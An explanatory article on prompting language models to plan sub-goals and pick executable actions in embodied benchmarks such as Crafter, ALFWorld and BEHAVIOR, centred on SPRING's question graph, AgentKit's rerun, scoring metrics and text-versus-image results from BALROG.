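# Prompting language models to plan sub-goals and choose executable actions from a fixed list

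## What a fixed action list is and how planning over it is scored

Planning over a fixed action list means using a language model, a program that predicts text, to direct an agent in an embodied environment, such as a survival game, a virtual home or a robot's kitchen. Researchers call these environments embodied because the agent has a location in them, acts there and sees the results. Each environment accepts only a limited set of actions, its action list, and cannot carry out any other instruction, however sensible.

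Planning usually runs as a loop. The agent receives an observation, which may be an image, text or data and often covers only part of the world. A program describes the observation in words and builds a planning prompt, which contains the situation, the goal, the action list and a question about what to do next. The model outputs an action, a game engine or low-level controller carries it out, and the agent receives the next observation. Some researchers instead have the model generate a whole plan at once and run it without calling the model again.

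The low-level controller handles much of the difficulty, out of the planner's view. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) includes a controller for simulated homes. It takes a text command such as "go to microwave 1", finds the shortest route on a ready-made map and issues the individual steps and turns, so the part of the system that chooses commands never deals with distances. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a controller exists for actions like "grab cup", which is a generous assumption for a physical robot. Even in late 2026, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), robot demonstrations generally work with a finite library of skills and a bounded set of tasks.

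### Preconditions, effects and a closed fridge

Suppose an agent in a kitchen has to fetch milk from a closed fridge. The action list includes "open fridge", "grab milk" and "close fridge". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can work, and effects, which are the changes it makes when it succeeds. "Open fridge" requires the agent to be standing near a closed fridge, and its effect is that the fridge is open. "Grab milk" requires the fridge to be open, and its effect is that the agent holds the milk.

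All three are listed actions. A listed action is executable when all its preconditions currently hold. While the fridge is shut, "open fridge" is executable but "grab milk" is not. Once the agent has opened the door, the reverse is true. If the model answers "summon milk", it has produced an invented action, one that the environment does not have.

A sub-goal is an intermediate result on the way to the goal and usually takes several actions to reach. Holding the milk is a sub-goal of making breakfast and takes two actions here. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, write sub-goals as conditions that must become true. In their sequence for cleaning a stained fridge, the cloth is soaked, the agent holds it, the agent is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. A planner still has to find the actions that bring about each condition.

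*TextWorld* (2018), which describes the text-game engine underneath ALFWorld, expresses the same ideas in logic. A state is a collection of facts, such as closed(fridge) and in(milk, fridge). An action is a rule that lists the facts it needs and the facts it produces. Opening the fridge replaces closed(fridge) with open(fridge) and leaves the agent's position unchanged. Since the facts and rules are explicit, the engine can test every rule against the current facts and list exactly the actions that would work.

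Papers use "admissible action" in two senses. Huang and colleagues use it for any action on the fixed list, whatever the current state. They combined 42 basic actions with every object each one allows and got 47,522 admissible steps. In TextWorld, an admissible command is one that would change the current state, so taking milk from a closed fridge is not admissible. *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces* (2018) uses the TextWorld definition. *Multi²* (2026) also uses the term for currently valid actions, noting that ALFWorld can supply the set of admissible commands at each step.

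The difference affects results because a planner given only the currently valid actions doesn't have to check preconditions itself. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agent, a small purpose-built text model, to pick from such a list. It overfitted without learning any preconditions, and it solved no tasks in the visual version of the same homes, where no engine was available to produce the list.

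### Four test environments

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game for research that resembles a simplified Minecraft. Its 17 actions are doing nothing, moving in four directions, a "do" action that interacts with whatever the agent faces, sleeping, placing four kinds of object and making six tools. An action has no effect if its requirements are not met. Progress is measured by 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making that pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron as well as a nearby table and furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The agent sees an image of the area around it, extending four cells to either side and three above and below on a 64 by 64 map, with its health, food, water, rest and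 inventory shown below. Crafter has no standard plan length. An episode lasts until the agent dies or 10,000 steps pass, so a planner makes hundreds of decisions in one game.

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) represents a household activity as a short program. For "watch tv", the steps are to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit and watch. Puig, Ra and colleagues collected 2,821 such programs from online workers, with an average of 11.6 steps, and built a simulator to act them out in furnished homes of about 357 objects each. The simulated agent has complete information about its surroundings, but a language model planning for it may have much less. Huang and colleagues gave the model a task name and a worked example from another task, but no information about the house.

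ALFWorld is a text version of ALFRED, a visual simulator of household tasks. It has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, examining one under a lamp, cleaning, heating or cooling one before putting it away, and finding and placing two objects. The agent receives observations as sentences. When it reaches a closed fridge, it reads that the fridge is closed and has to open it to learn what is inside. After a failed action it reads "Nothing happens", without an explanation. The planning prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten skills, including going, taking, putting, opening, heating and looking. The scripted expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote handles a heating task in six stages: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put it there. Searching drawers and cabinets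 adds more actions, and their training runs stopped at 50 steps.

BEHAVIOR comes closest to controlling a physical robot. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines 100 household chores in homes with realistic physics, where the agent receives camera images, depth and other sensor readings and issues motor commands 30 times a second. A chore takes between 300 and 20,000 of these commands. The benchmark also has six ready-made actions (navigate to, grasp, place on top, place inside, open, close), which use exact object positions that the agent cannot see. Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 1,000 activities, 50 scenes and more than 9,000 objects, with most of the activities chosen through a survey of 1,461 people about what they want robots to do. For language models, Li, Zhao and colleagues wrote a symbolic layer with 30 actions, in which the planner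 works from named objects and their states instead of images. Plans there average 14.6 steps, compared with an average of 8.76 on the VirtualHome tasks they selected.

### Executability and goal success

Executability is the share of plans that the environment can run from start to finish. Huang and colleagues count a plan as executable if it parses, meaning it contains only allowed actions and recognisable objects, and if each step meets its preconditions. They averaged executability over 88 tasks in seven simulated homes.

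Executability alone can be badly misleading, because a plan that sends the agent wandering around the house is highly executable but useless. In the same tests, GPT-2, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 39.40% executability, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, reached 7.79%. The small models scored higher mostly by ignoring the task and copying the example plan from the prompt.

Goal success measures whether the world ends up as it should. BEHAVIOR makes this checkable by writing each goal as a set of logical conditions, such as "the fridge is not stained", so any sequence of actions that leads to the right result counts. Its success score Q is the fraction of those conditions that hold. When a goal allows several arrangements, such as either of two apples in either of two jars, Q is the score for whichever arrangement gives the highest fraction. ALFWorld measures both complete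 and partial success. For example, an agent told to put a hot potato on the countertop gets a third of the credit if it puts a cold one there.

VirtualHome originally had no such conditions, so Huang and colleagues asked ten people to judge whether each plan would accomplish its task. They also measured overlap with human-written programs. This measure is weaker because raters employed by Puig and colleagues had found only 64% of a sample of those programs complete. Li, Zhao and colleagues later annotated goals for 338 VirtualHome tasks. Some of these goals are actions that don't change the final state, such as touching the cat in "pet the cat".

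Executability and goal success come apart in practice. In the 2024 tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues on BEHAVIOR, 91% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview ran to the end and 81% achieved the goal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 69% and 60%. Roughly one plan in ten, for both models, ran without any complaint from the simulator and still missed the goal. (Finding out which step was at fault takes a further sorting of errors by type.)

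### Crafter's reward and score

Crafter has no single goal, so it needs different measures. The agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, loses 0.1 for each health point lost, and gains 0.1 for each point regained. Since health never exceeds nine points, the total reward is close to a count of achievements, with a maximum of about 22.

The score works from success rates instead. For each achievement i, let s_i be the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks it, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let N = 22 be the number of achievements. Then

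S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

This is a geometric mean with 1 added to each rate, so that a single zero does not wipe out the whole product, and 1 subtracted at the end. Hafner's reason for choosing it is that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a real advance, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. A game with just those two achievements shows the effect:

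| Agent | Wood | Diamond | Ordinary average | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0% | 45.0 | √(91 × 1) − 1 = 8.5 |
| More reliable with wood | 95% | 0% | 47.5 | √(96 × 1) − 1 = 8.8 |
| Occasional diamond | 90% | 1% | 45.5 | √(91 × 2) − 1 = 12.5 |

The ordinary average and the reward, which counts every unlock equally, both favour the extra wood. The score strongly favours the diamond, because going from 0% to 1% doubles the term 1 + s_i, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by about 5%. With all 22 achievements, both gains are smaller, but the diamond is still worth about thirteen times as much on the logarithmic scale. Entering the rates as fractions between 0 and 1 instead of percentages reverses the ranking.

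The choice of measure can change how impressive a planner looks. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose Crafter actions from a text description of the screen and rules extracted from Hafner's paper, with no training in the game. They compared it with DreamerV3, then the best agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). GPT-4 led narrowly on reward, 12.3 to 11.7, but by much more on score, 27.3% to 14.5%, because it far more often reached achievements deep in the dependency chain, such as stone tools and iron. Hafner's human experts had a reward of 14.3 and a score of 50.5%.

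Some of the gap in score probably comes from the protocol. Hafner computes a trained agent's success rates over every episode of its million training steps, including the early ones when it performs poorly, but takes its reward only from the last 100,000 steps. GPT-4 had no such early phase to lower its average. Five trials is also a small sample for estimating rare events, which the score weighs most heavily.

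### Why researchers turned to language models

Agents that learn only by trial and error start without knowing that wood can be made into tools or that milk is kept in fridges. None of Hafner's three reward-trained agents collected iron within the million-step budget, and the agent that Srivastava and colleagues trained on raw motor commands satisfied no goal conditions on the twelve simplest BEHAVIOR chores. Language models have learned many everyday procedures from text. In 2022 human judges rated 77.86% of GPT-3's free-form household plans as able to complete the task, compared with 70.05% of plans that people had written within VirtualHome's restricted vocabulary. But only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans ran, so Huang and colleagues translated each free-text step into the nearest listed action. The model would write "microwave the chocolate milk" in an environment that recognises neither the verb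 nor the drink, or "open TV" where the accepted command is "switch on TV". A planner can't work out which commands a particular simulator accepts from general knowledge of kitchens and living rooms, so it has to get them from its prompt or from the environment's responses.

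## One decision from observation to action

In 2023, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 play Crafter using a system called SPRING, which is the clearest published example of how a planner gets from an observation to one listed action. At every step of the game, a program sends the model nine questions in separate calls, and only the answer to the last becomes an action.

Every call gives the model two texts, its own summary of the rules in Hafner's paper and a description of the screen. The description lists the nearest object of each kind with its distance and direction, whatever the agent is facing, the agent's health, food, drink and energy, and its inventory.

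### The nine questions

Here are the questions in paraphrase, in the order in which GPT-4 answers them in the published transcript of a game:

1. What objects are in view, what does each provide, and what does it require?
2. What was the player's last action?
3. For each of those objects, do the requirements for interacting with it hold?
4. What are the top three sub-tasks, and what priority does each have out of five?
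5. What does the top sub-task require, and what should the player do first?
6. Which five actions should the player take, choosing only from the action list? Give each one's requirement and its priority out of five.
7. For each of those five actions, do the requirements hold?
8. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
9. Which of the executable actions is best?

SPRING calls a sub-goal a "sub-task". It makes a separate model call just to check preconditions. It relies on an instruction, the word "only" in question 6, to prevent invented actions at this stage, but GPT-4 didn't always follow it. GPT-4's first list in the transcript includes "Collect Wood", which is a Crafter achievement but not an action.

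### Which answers feed which questions

The prompt for each question leaves out most of what the model has already written. It contains the rules summary, the last two observations, and the answers to those questions on which this one depends. For question v at step t,

A(v, t) = LLM(C, d(t−1), d(t), {A(u, t) : v depends on u}, v)

where C is the rules summary, d(t) is the description of the screen at step t, and A(u, t) is the answer to an earlier question u at the same step. The check on the five actions depends on the list of five actions, for example, so the model sees that list when it does the check. Answers that the check doesn't depend on stay out of its prompt.

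The questions and their dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Because there are no loops, the program can always find an order in which every question comes after the ones it depends on (a topological order). It starts with questions that need no earlier answer, such as what is in view, then repeatedly picks one whose dependencies have all been answered, and ends with the choice of action.

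The question "did the last action succeed?" comes eighth in the transcript, after the sub-tasks and the candidate actions, so neither of those can depend on the answer. If GPT-4 works out that its last action failed, and why, that can influence at most the final choice, after the five candidates are fixed. The finding is also lost at the next step, when the model starts again from two observations and the rules, with none of its earlier answers.

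### A constructed example

The following situation is constructed, not taken from a recorded game. The agent is facing a tree one step to its west. Grass is one step east, a table is five steps east and a zombie is three steps north. The agent's health is 4/9, its food, drink and energy are all 7/9, and it holds one wood. On the previous timestep, it faced the same tree with an empty inventory and chose Do, Crafter's all-purpose interaction.

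Good answers to the first five questions might run like this:

1. The tree provides wood and needs no tool. The table allows crafting and requires the player to be near it. The zombie provides nothing and is dangerous. Grass is for walking on.
2. Do.
3. Tree: yes, the agent is facing it. Table: no, it is five steps away. Zombie: no, it is out of reach. Grass: yes.
4. Make a wood pickaxe (priority 5), get away from the zombie (4), collect more wood (3).
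5. The pickaxe requires a nearby table and wood in the inventory. The agent has the wood, so it should head for the table.

The sixth answer proposes five actions, and the seventh checks them. The requirements below come from the rules text, and 5 is the highest priority.

| Candidate action | Priority | Requirement | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Wood Pickaxe | 5 | Nearby table; wood in inventory | No, the table is five steps away |
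| Move East | 4 | Flat ground to the east | Yes, there is grass |
| Do | 3 | Facing a creature or material, with any necessary tool | Yes, facing a tree |
| Place Table | 2 | Wood in inventory | Yes, one wood |
| Move South | 1 | Flat ground to the south | Can't tell |

The eighth answer is that the last action succeeded, since the inventory went from no wood to one. The ninth is Move East, which a simple text match then turns into a game command.

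Make Wood Pickaxe is a listed action and ranks first because it serves the top sub-task most directly, but the agent can't execute it yet. Move East is the best remaining action because it brings the table within four steps and takes the agent slightly farther from the zombie. After three more moves east, the agent is next to the table and Make Wood Pickaxe passes the same check. With health at 4/9, putting the zombie first among the sub-tasks would be just as defensible, and here it would lead to the same move.

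Move South gets "can't tell" because the description names only the nearest grass, which is to the east. GPT-4 gave much the same answer about moving south at step 197 of the published game. Place Table passes because it fits the rules text, but it would fail in the real game. *AgentKit* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to SPRING, gave its agent the same rules. The agent tried to place a table with one wood, failed, and worked out over the next three steps that a table requires two. Hafner's paper doesn't give the amount, so checking against a summary of that paper could not have caught the problem.

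GPT-4 could also get the check wrong when it had been given the rule. At step 199 of the transcript, the agent held one wood and a table was five steps to the south-east. The model marked the requirements for Make Wood Sword as met because a table was nearby, but crafting requires the agent to be next to the table. The mistake did no harm this time because the agent's drink level had reached zero and the model chose to look for water instead.

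If a planner ranks candidates first and checks them second, all five may fail, leaving the final question with nothing to choose from. *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that checks before it chooses. It ranks sub-tasks, removes every action that the current situation rules out, and then picks one of the remaining actions. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, it earned rewards comparable to those of human players in Crafter. The agent also learns its rules from recordings of human play and adds a step that devises strategies, so the result can't be attributed to the order of the checks.

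### What the graph added with GPT-4

Wu and colleagues tested whether the structure mattered by changing how they asked for the action while keeping the model and the rules text the same. They ran each condition for five games.

| How GPT-4 chose its action | Questions per step | Reward | Deepest achievement level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine questions in a graph | 9 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 6 |
| "Let's think step by step", then choose | 2 | 7.3 ± 4.4 | 5 |
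| The same nine questions in a plain list | 9 | 4.3 ± 3.9 | 4 |
| The final question alone | 1 | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 2 |

The achievement levels count how far down Crafter's chain of dependencies the agent got, out of seven.

For comparison, an agent in the paper that acts at random gets a reward of 2.1, so GPT-4 with only the final question was hardly better than chance, even though it had the full rules. With the plain list, it did about as well as PPO (4.2) and a little worse than Rainbow (5.0), two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. With step-by-step prompting, it beat both of them and ELLM (6.0), a trained agent that gets its exploration goals from a language model, but not DreamerV2 (9.0). It needed the graph to do about as well as DreamerV3, and it still scored below the human experts. All the trained agents had at least a million steps of practice, and ELLM had five million.

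The comparison between the graph and the plain list is the most informative, because the nine questions are identical and only the visible earlier answers differ. Wu and colleagues attribute the eight-point gap to forgetting. They found that when the prompt included all the previous questions and answers, GPT-4 often ignored the early ones. It might establish that mining the stone ahead required a wooden pickaxe, then fail to consider this when proposing actions. "Forgets" is their word, but the earlier answers were still in the prompt, and the later ones contradicted them.

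The constructed example shows how this could happen. In a plain list, the final question comes after eight others, and by then the pickaxe has appeared as the top sub-task, as the top action and once as an action that fails its check. A model that follows the overall gist of the text will choose the pickaxe and waste the step. In the graph, most of that text has been removed by the time the model has to choose.

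This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from reading transcripts. Wu and colleagues measured the reward gap but did not count how often the answers disagreed under each prompt.

Five games per condition is also very few. Wu and colleagues report standard deviations, which allow a rough check with Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance. It gives strong evidence that the graph beats the plain list (p of about 0.01) and overwhelming evidence that it beats the final question alone. The graph's lead over "think step by step" is borderline (p of about 0.06), and the step-by-step runs varied so much that some of them probably did as well as the graph. The graph's scores were much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.7 against 4.4, which is arguably as interesting as its average. Step-by-step prompting's three-point lead over the plain list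 is well within noise, so these results are not good evidence that nine badly arranged questions are worse than a loose instruction to think.

The graph was not enough to make weaker models play well. GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 3.3 with the same nine questions, which Wu and colleagues attributed to its trouble with fine-grained instructions. They tested other models of the time only with the step-by-step prompt. Several did worse than random play, with the Claude of early 2023 and Alpaca-30b both scoring 0.1 and Google's Bard scoring −0.9.

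### The rerun on GPT-4-turbo

The most serious evidence against SPRING comes from AgentKit, a toolkit for building question graphs of this kind that seven of SPRING's eight authors also worked on. For comparison, AgentKit reran SPRING's published code on GPT-4-turbo, OpenAI's cheaper successor to GPT-4.

| Agent | Model | Reward | Crafter score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING, original result | GPT-4 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 27.3% | $243 |
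| SPRING, rerun | GPT-4-turbo | 7.1 ± 3.4 | 7.7% | $85 |
| AgentKit | Mix of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.8 ± 2.1 | 20.6% | $138 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4-turbo | 3.9 ± 1.6 | not given | $20 |

On the newer model, SPRING's reward fell by over 40%, from 12.3 to 7.1. That put it behind DreamerV2, so its claim to beat the best trained agent no longer held. Chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, got 3.9. The graph may well have kept its relative advantage, because the ratio of 7.1 to 3.9 is about the same as the ratio of 12.3 to 7.3 in the original tests, although the chain-of-thought prompts may not have been identical.

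Wu and colleagues offer two explanations in the AgentKit paper. They observed that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning, and they suspect that its better instruction-following also hurt its performance, because a model that applies the rules consistently is more likely to get stuck where the rules are wrong. This fits how SPRING works. When the agent wrongly concludes that one wood is enough to place a table, the action fails, the diagnosis comes too late to change the candidates, and the next step begins from the same rules and nearly the same observation. A consistent model can then make the same proposal repeatedly, while an erratic one eventually tries something else. In SPRING's tests of the rules text, GPT-4 got past one missing rule by guesswork.

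AgentKit's agent addresses this with a larger graph, which includes questions comparing what happened with what should have happened, a summary of the last 25 steps, and a store of facts missing from the rules. The agent used that store to record how much material a table takes. It scored 12.8, a negligible improvement on SPRING's original 12.3 but 80% more than SPRING scored in the rerun.

It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from the graph, because the agent also got a fuller description of the game, including the four squares around it, the two nearest objects of each kind, and a list of the achievements still to unlock. The list alone could raise the score a good deal, since the game gives one point per new achievement. The results also come from just three games.

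AgentKit's Crafter score, 20.6%, is lower than SPRING's original 27.3%, although its reward is higher. Wu and colleagues say this is because SPRING tended to reach less important achievements by chance, such as eating a plant, which raises the score more than the reward. Sample size probably plays a part too. Over three games, an achievement's success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so rare achievements will often get a zero, and zeros lower the score sharply. Such zeros are less common over five games.

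The rerun seems to have had little effect on how others cite SPRING. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the original GPT-4 figures as a baseline.

### What a game costs

SPRING makes nine calls per step. Wu and colleagues put a typical game at around 300 steps and the worst case at 500, or 4,500 calls. At the GPT-4 prices of October 2023, about $0.06 a call, a typical game would cost about $160 and the longest up to $270. A five-game condition could therefore cost over $1,000, which may explain why there are only five games.

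AgentKit saves money in two ways. The model can choose to repeat an action several times without further calls, which cuts costs by a third on average, and the program skips the planning questions while the current sub-goals still apply, which saves more than a third of the tokens. AgentKit costs $138, well below the estimated $243 for SPRING on GPT-4 but more than the $85 for SPRING on GPT-4-turbo.

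Trained agents can need far fewer language model calls. *EnvGen* (2024) describes a small agent with 4 million parameters that practised in variants of Crafter designed by a language model. It scored 32.2%, above SPRING's best, with four model calls in total. Unlike SPRING, it needed training, so a planner that prompts a model with nine questions makes most sense where practice is impossible or expensive.

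### Whether the gain survives on newer models

There seems to be no published run of SPRING's nine questions on a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. This gap matters because such a model already does much of the reasoning that the questions were meant to elicit from GPT-4. The nearest tests suggest that a fixed, hand-written script is a poor choice for newer models, but that several parts of it still help, namely a short and relevant context, a separate check on actions, and some memory.

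The script had trouble outside Crafter, even with GPT-4. In *PADME*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it against their own system, with five runs in each of four settings where the agent has a written procedure to follow. The figures below are "final match" rates, which reflect whether a run ends with the right action. "Action only" is the bare approach that scored no better than random in Crafter.

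| Setting | SPRING | Action only |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Recipes | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Business processes | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The ALFWorld gap is within the noise, but the ScienceWorld gap is not. Garg and colleagues think the bare approach did well because it has fewer reasoning steps where errors can build up. A written procedure also answers most of what SPRING's sub-task questions are meant to work out, so this test is less favourable to SPRING than an open-ended game. A script written for Crafter must be rewritten for each new setting, and here the builders of a competing system rewrote it.

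The best recent evidence on graphs comes from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*. The points in their graph are steps of a task instead of questions, and each arrow carries notes on when to move to the next step and what to avoid. Before each action, an extra model call reads the graph and writes a short piece of advice, which the planner is free to ignore. On ALFWorld this raised the success rate of all four models they tried:

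| Model | No graph | With graph advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.1% | 39.6% |

Success depended heavily on how much of the graph the model saw. In a further test on a subset of ALFWorld tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 72.6% of the time with no graph, 81.5% when the advice drew only on the part of the graph within two steps of the agent's last action, and 54.5% when it drew on the whole graph. SPRING's questions showed a similar pattern, where the same material helped in small relevant pieces and hurt as a whole. Even when the advice was limited to the nearby part of the graph, the system used 55% more tokens than the planner alone.

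In one small test, a reasoning routine that worked in a short prompt usually failed in a long one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a fixed routine on a single puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the puzzle every time when the routine was in a 10-line prompt, but only 0 to 30% of the time when it was in a 60-line prompt from a working product. The longer prompt had accumulated instructions that made the model state its conclusion before the routine could help.

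Hand-written structure can also make a model perform worse. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to its instructions over a long conversation, Lu and colleagues' expert-written graph lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 58.9%. After an automatic process repeatedly revised the graph based on failed runs, accuracy reached 92.9%. SPRING does not revise its questions in this way.

Two studies outside embodied environments reached different results on how scripts affect reasoning models. In a simulated market, *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found that a reasoning model did worse with a prompt that duplicated its own deliberation and better with one that separated the work into phases. The same separation hurt GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering. *AstroMind* (2026), a benchmark about spacecraft behaviour, found that enforced decomposition and self-checking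 improved Qwen3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and helped the older Llama-3 less. Neither study supports a general rule, except perhaps that a script needs testing on the model that will run it.

SPRING starts from scratch at every step, which seems to be the part of its design to drop. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on video games, with and without their own reasoning from earlier steps in the prompt. Without that earlier reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels instead of 65%, and Qwen3.5-397B solved 19% instead of 55%. Results on embodied tasks were similar. When *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) removed the record of exploration and progress from an ALFWorld agent, success fell by 15.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and 17.9 on unfamiliar ones.

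The separate check on actions has held up better. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 241 ScienceWorld tasks. The type of error that its action check targets appeared in 30 tasks without the check and in none with it. These results come from a single run and count errors, not failed tasks, but a late-2026 model still made these mistakes without the check.

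## Describing the current state in words

A model can check an action's preconditions only against the facts in its prompt. Wu and colleagues write SPRING's first step as d = D(s), where s is the true state of the game, D is the describer (a program that turns the state into text) and d is the description that the model receives. Suppose two states differ only in the cell south of the agent, which is grass in one and water in the other, and D leaves that cell out. Both states then give the same d, and the model can be wrong either by approving Move South when the cell is water or by rejecting it when the cell is grass. A stronger model may guess better, but it needs another observation to know which state it is in.

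### What a usable description contains

A planner for Crafter needs six kinds of fact.

| Fact | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The object the agent is facing | Do, which acts only on the cell directly in front |
| Distance and direction of other objects | The six Make actions, which need a table nearby, and the route to anything out of reach |
| Inventory, with counts | Placing a table, which takes two wood, or a furnace, which takes four stones |
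| Health, food, drink and energy | Sleep, which requires energy below the maximum, and the choice between safety and progress |
| What changed since the last step | Noticing that a zombie has come closer or that health has dropped |
| Whether the last action worked | Repeating the action, moving on or doubting the rules |

The published SPRING game shows what happens when the description leaves out whether the last action succeeded. The first description reads that the agent "took action make_wood_sword", although the inventory is empty and there is no table in view. GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell whether the action had succeeded. But earlier in the same step it had answered that the agent could kill a cow because it had "crafted a wood sword", and one step later it again assumed the agent had a sword. It didn't take the empty inventory into account until the third step. The mistake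 did no harm because the agent was walking towards a tree anyway. Still, the prompt included only the attempt, so the model had to infer the outcome. A line of code could have checked the inventory for a sword and written "Make Wood Sword failed".

In AgentKit, Wu and colleagues left this job to the model but had it list every change in the surroundings, inventory and condition, with exact numbers, before it judged whether the action had worked.

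State descriptions for later Crafter agents have kept much the same contents. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) turn the screen into text that covers the agent's condition, inventory, surroundings and whatever it is facing.

### Two Crafter formats, line by line

SPRING's describer divides the screen into a nine-by-nine grid, with the world in the top seven rows and the agent's condition and inventory in the bottom two. It compares each cell with stored pictures of every background and object, keeps the best match, and works out how far away each object is. AgentKit's format is more detailed. For each line of the description, the last column of the table below gives the check that fails when that line is missing.

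| Line | SPRING | AgentKit | What the planner can't check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faced cell | Missing from the template in the paper, but present in the published game | Present | Whether Do has anything to act on |
| Four neighbouring cells | No | Yes | Whether there is flat ground in the direction of a move |
| Objects in view | Nearest one of each kind | Nearest two of each kind | Whether it is safe to sleep |
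| Position of each object | "5 steps to your south-east" | The same, plus "2S 3E" | Whether the next move lines the agent up with the object, so that it can face it |
| Condition and inventory | Yes | Yes | Whether the agent can sleep, place or make things |
| Earlier steps | Previous description | Previous description and a summary of the last 25 steps | Whether the last action worked |
| Achievements still to unlock | No | Yes | Whether a sub-goal will still earn a point |

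The final line isn't a precondition of any action, but without it a planner may make a second wood pickaxe, which earns nothing.

In AgentKit's sample observation, the agent has 1/9 health, with zombies directly to its west and east and grass to its north and south. SPRING's format would name only one of the zombies, so the planner might approve a move straight into the other. AgentKit's format names both, but would omit a third unless it stood next to the agent.

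Both describers also depend on a readable screen. SPRING's detector switches off at night, when Crafter's picture becomes too dark and noisy to match reliably. Unless the description includes this, a planner can't distinguish a screen with no zombies from one the describer couldn't read.

### BALROG: the same games with and without pictures

A model that accepts images could in principle skip the describer and look at the screen. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested how much pictures help in six games: BabyAI (short errands on a grid), Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI (puzzles in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks), MiniHack (small dungeon tasks) and NetHack (a dungeon game that takes people years to master).

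TextWorld already consists of text. For the other environments, a program writes the observations. BabyAI's observations are template sentences such as "a blue box 3 steps right". Crafter's closely resemble SPRING's and include the cell the agent is facing. MiniHack and NetHack add a map drawn in typed characters. The first prompt gives the rules and the action list, with a short description of each action. After that, the model receives the last 16 observations and its own actions, and answers with the next action. If the answer isn't on the list, the program reports this to the model and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing. The prompts contain no worked examples and no request to reason first.

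Scores run from 0 to 100. In Crafter, the score is the percentage of the 22 achievements the agent unlocks, while in BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI each attempt scores either 0 or 100. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page lists 5 to 25 runs per task.

In the image condition, the model gets a picture of the current screen in addition to the full text. Earlier observations stay as text, because more pictures would have cost too much. So BALROG compares text with text plus one picture, and a model could match its text score simply by ignoring the picture. These are the average scores from November 2024:

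| Model | Text only | Text plus image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 | +0.3 |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models did worse with the picture, by about three to five standard errors. Claude's gain is within the noise.

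Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain from images is probably an artefact. Google's safety filter flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so both Gemini models scored zero on that game. TextWorld has no pictures, so this zero presumably counts only towards the text average. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average would be 21.0 × 6/5 = 25.2, almost the same as its score with images. Gemini 1.5 Flash's text average, which is tied with its score with images, would rise to 17.6, nearly three points higher.

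Results for individual games are less uniform than the averages. In Crafter, the best score with images (37.3%) was higher than the best without (33.1%, by GPT-4o), but Llama 3.2 90B's score fell so sharply with images that it was lower than the smaller 11B version's. Paglieri and colleagues write that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse with images on BabyAI, but in their results Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 82%.

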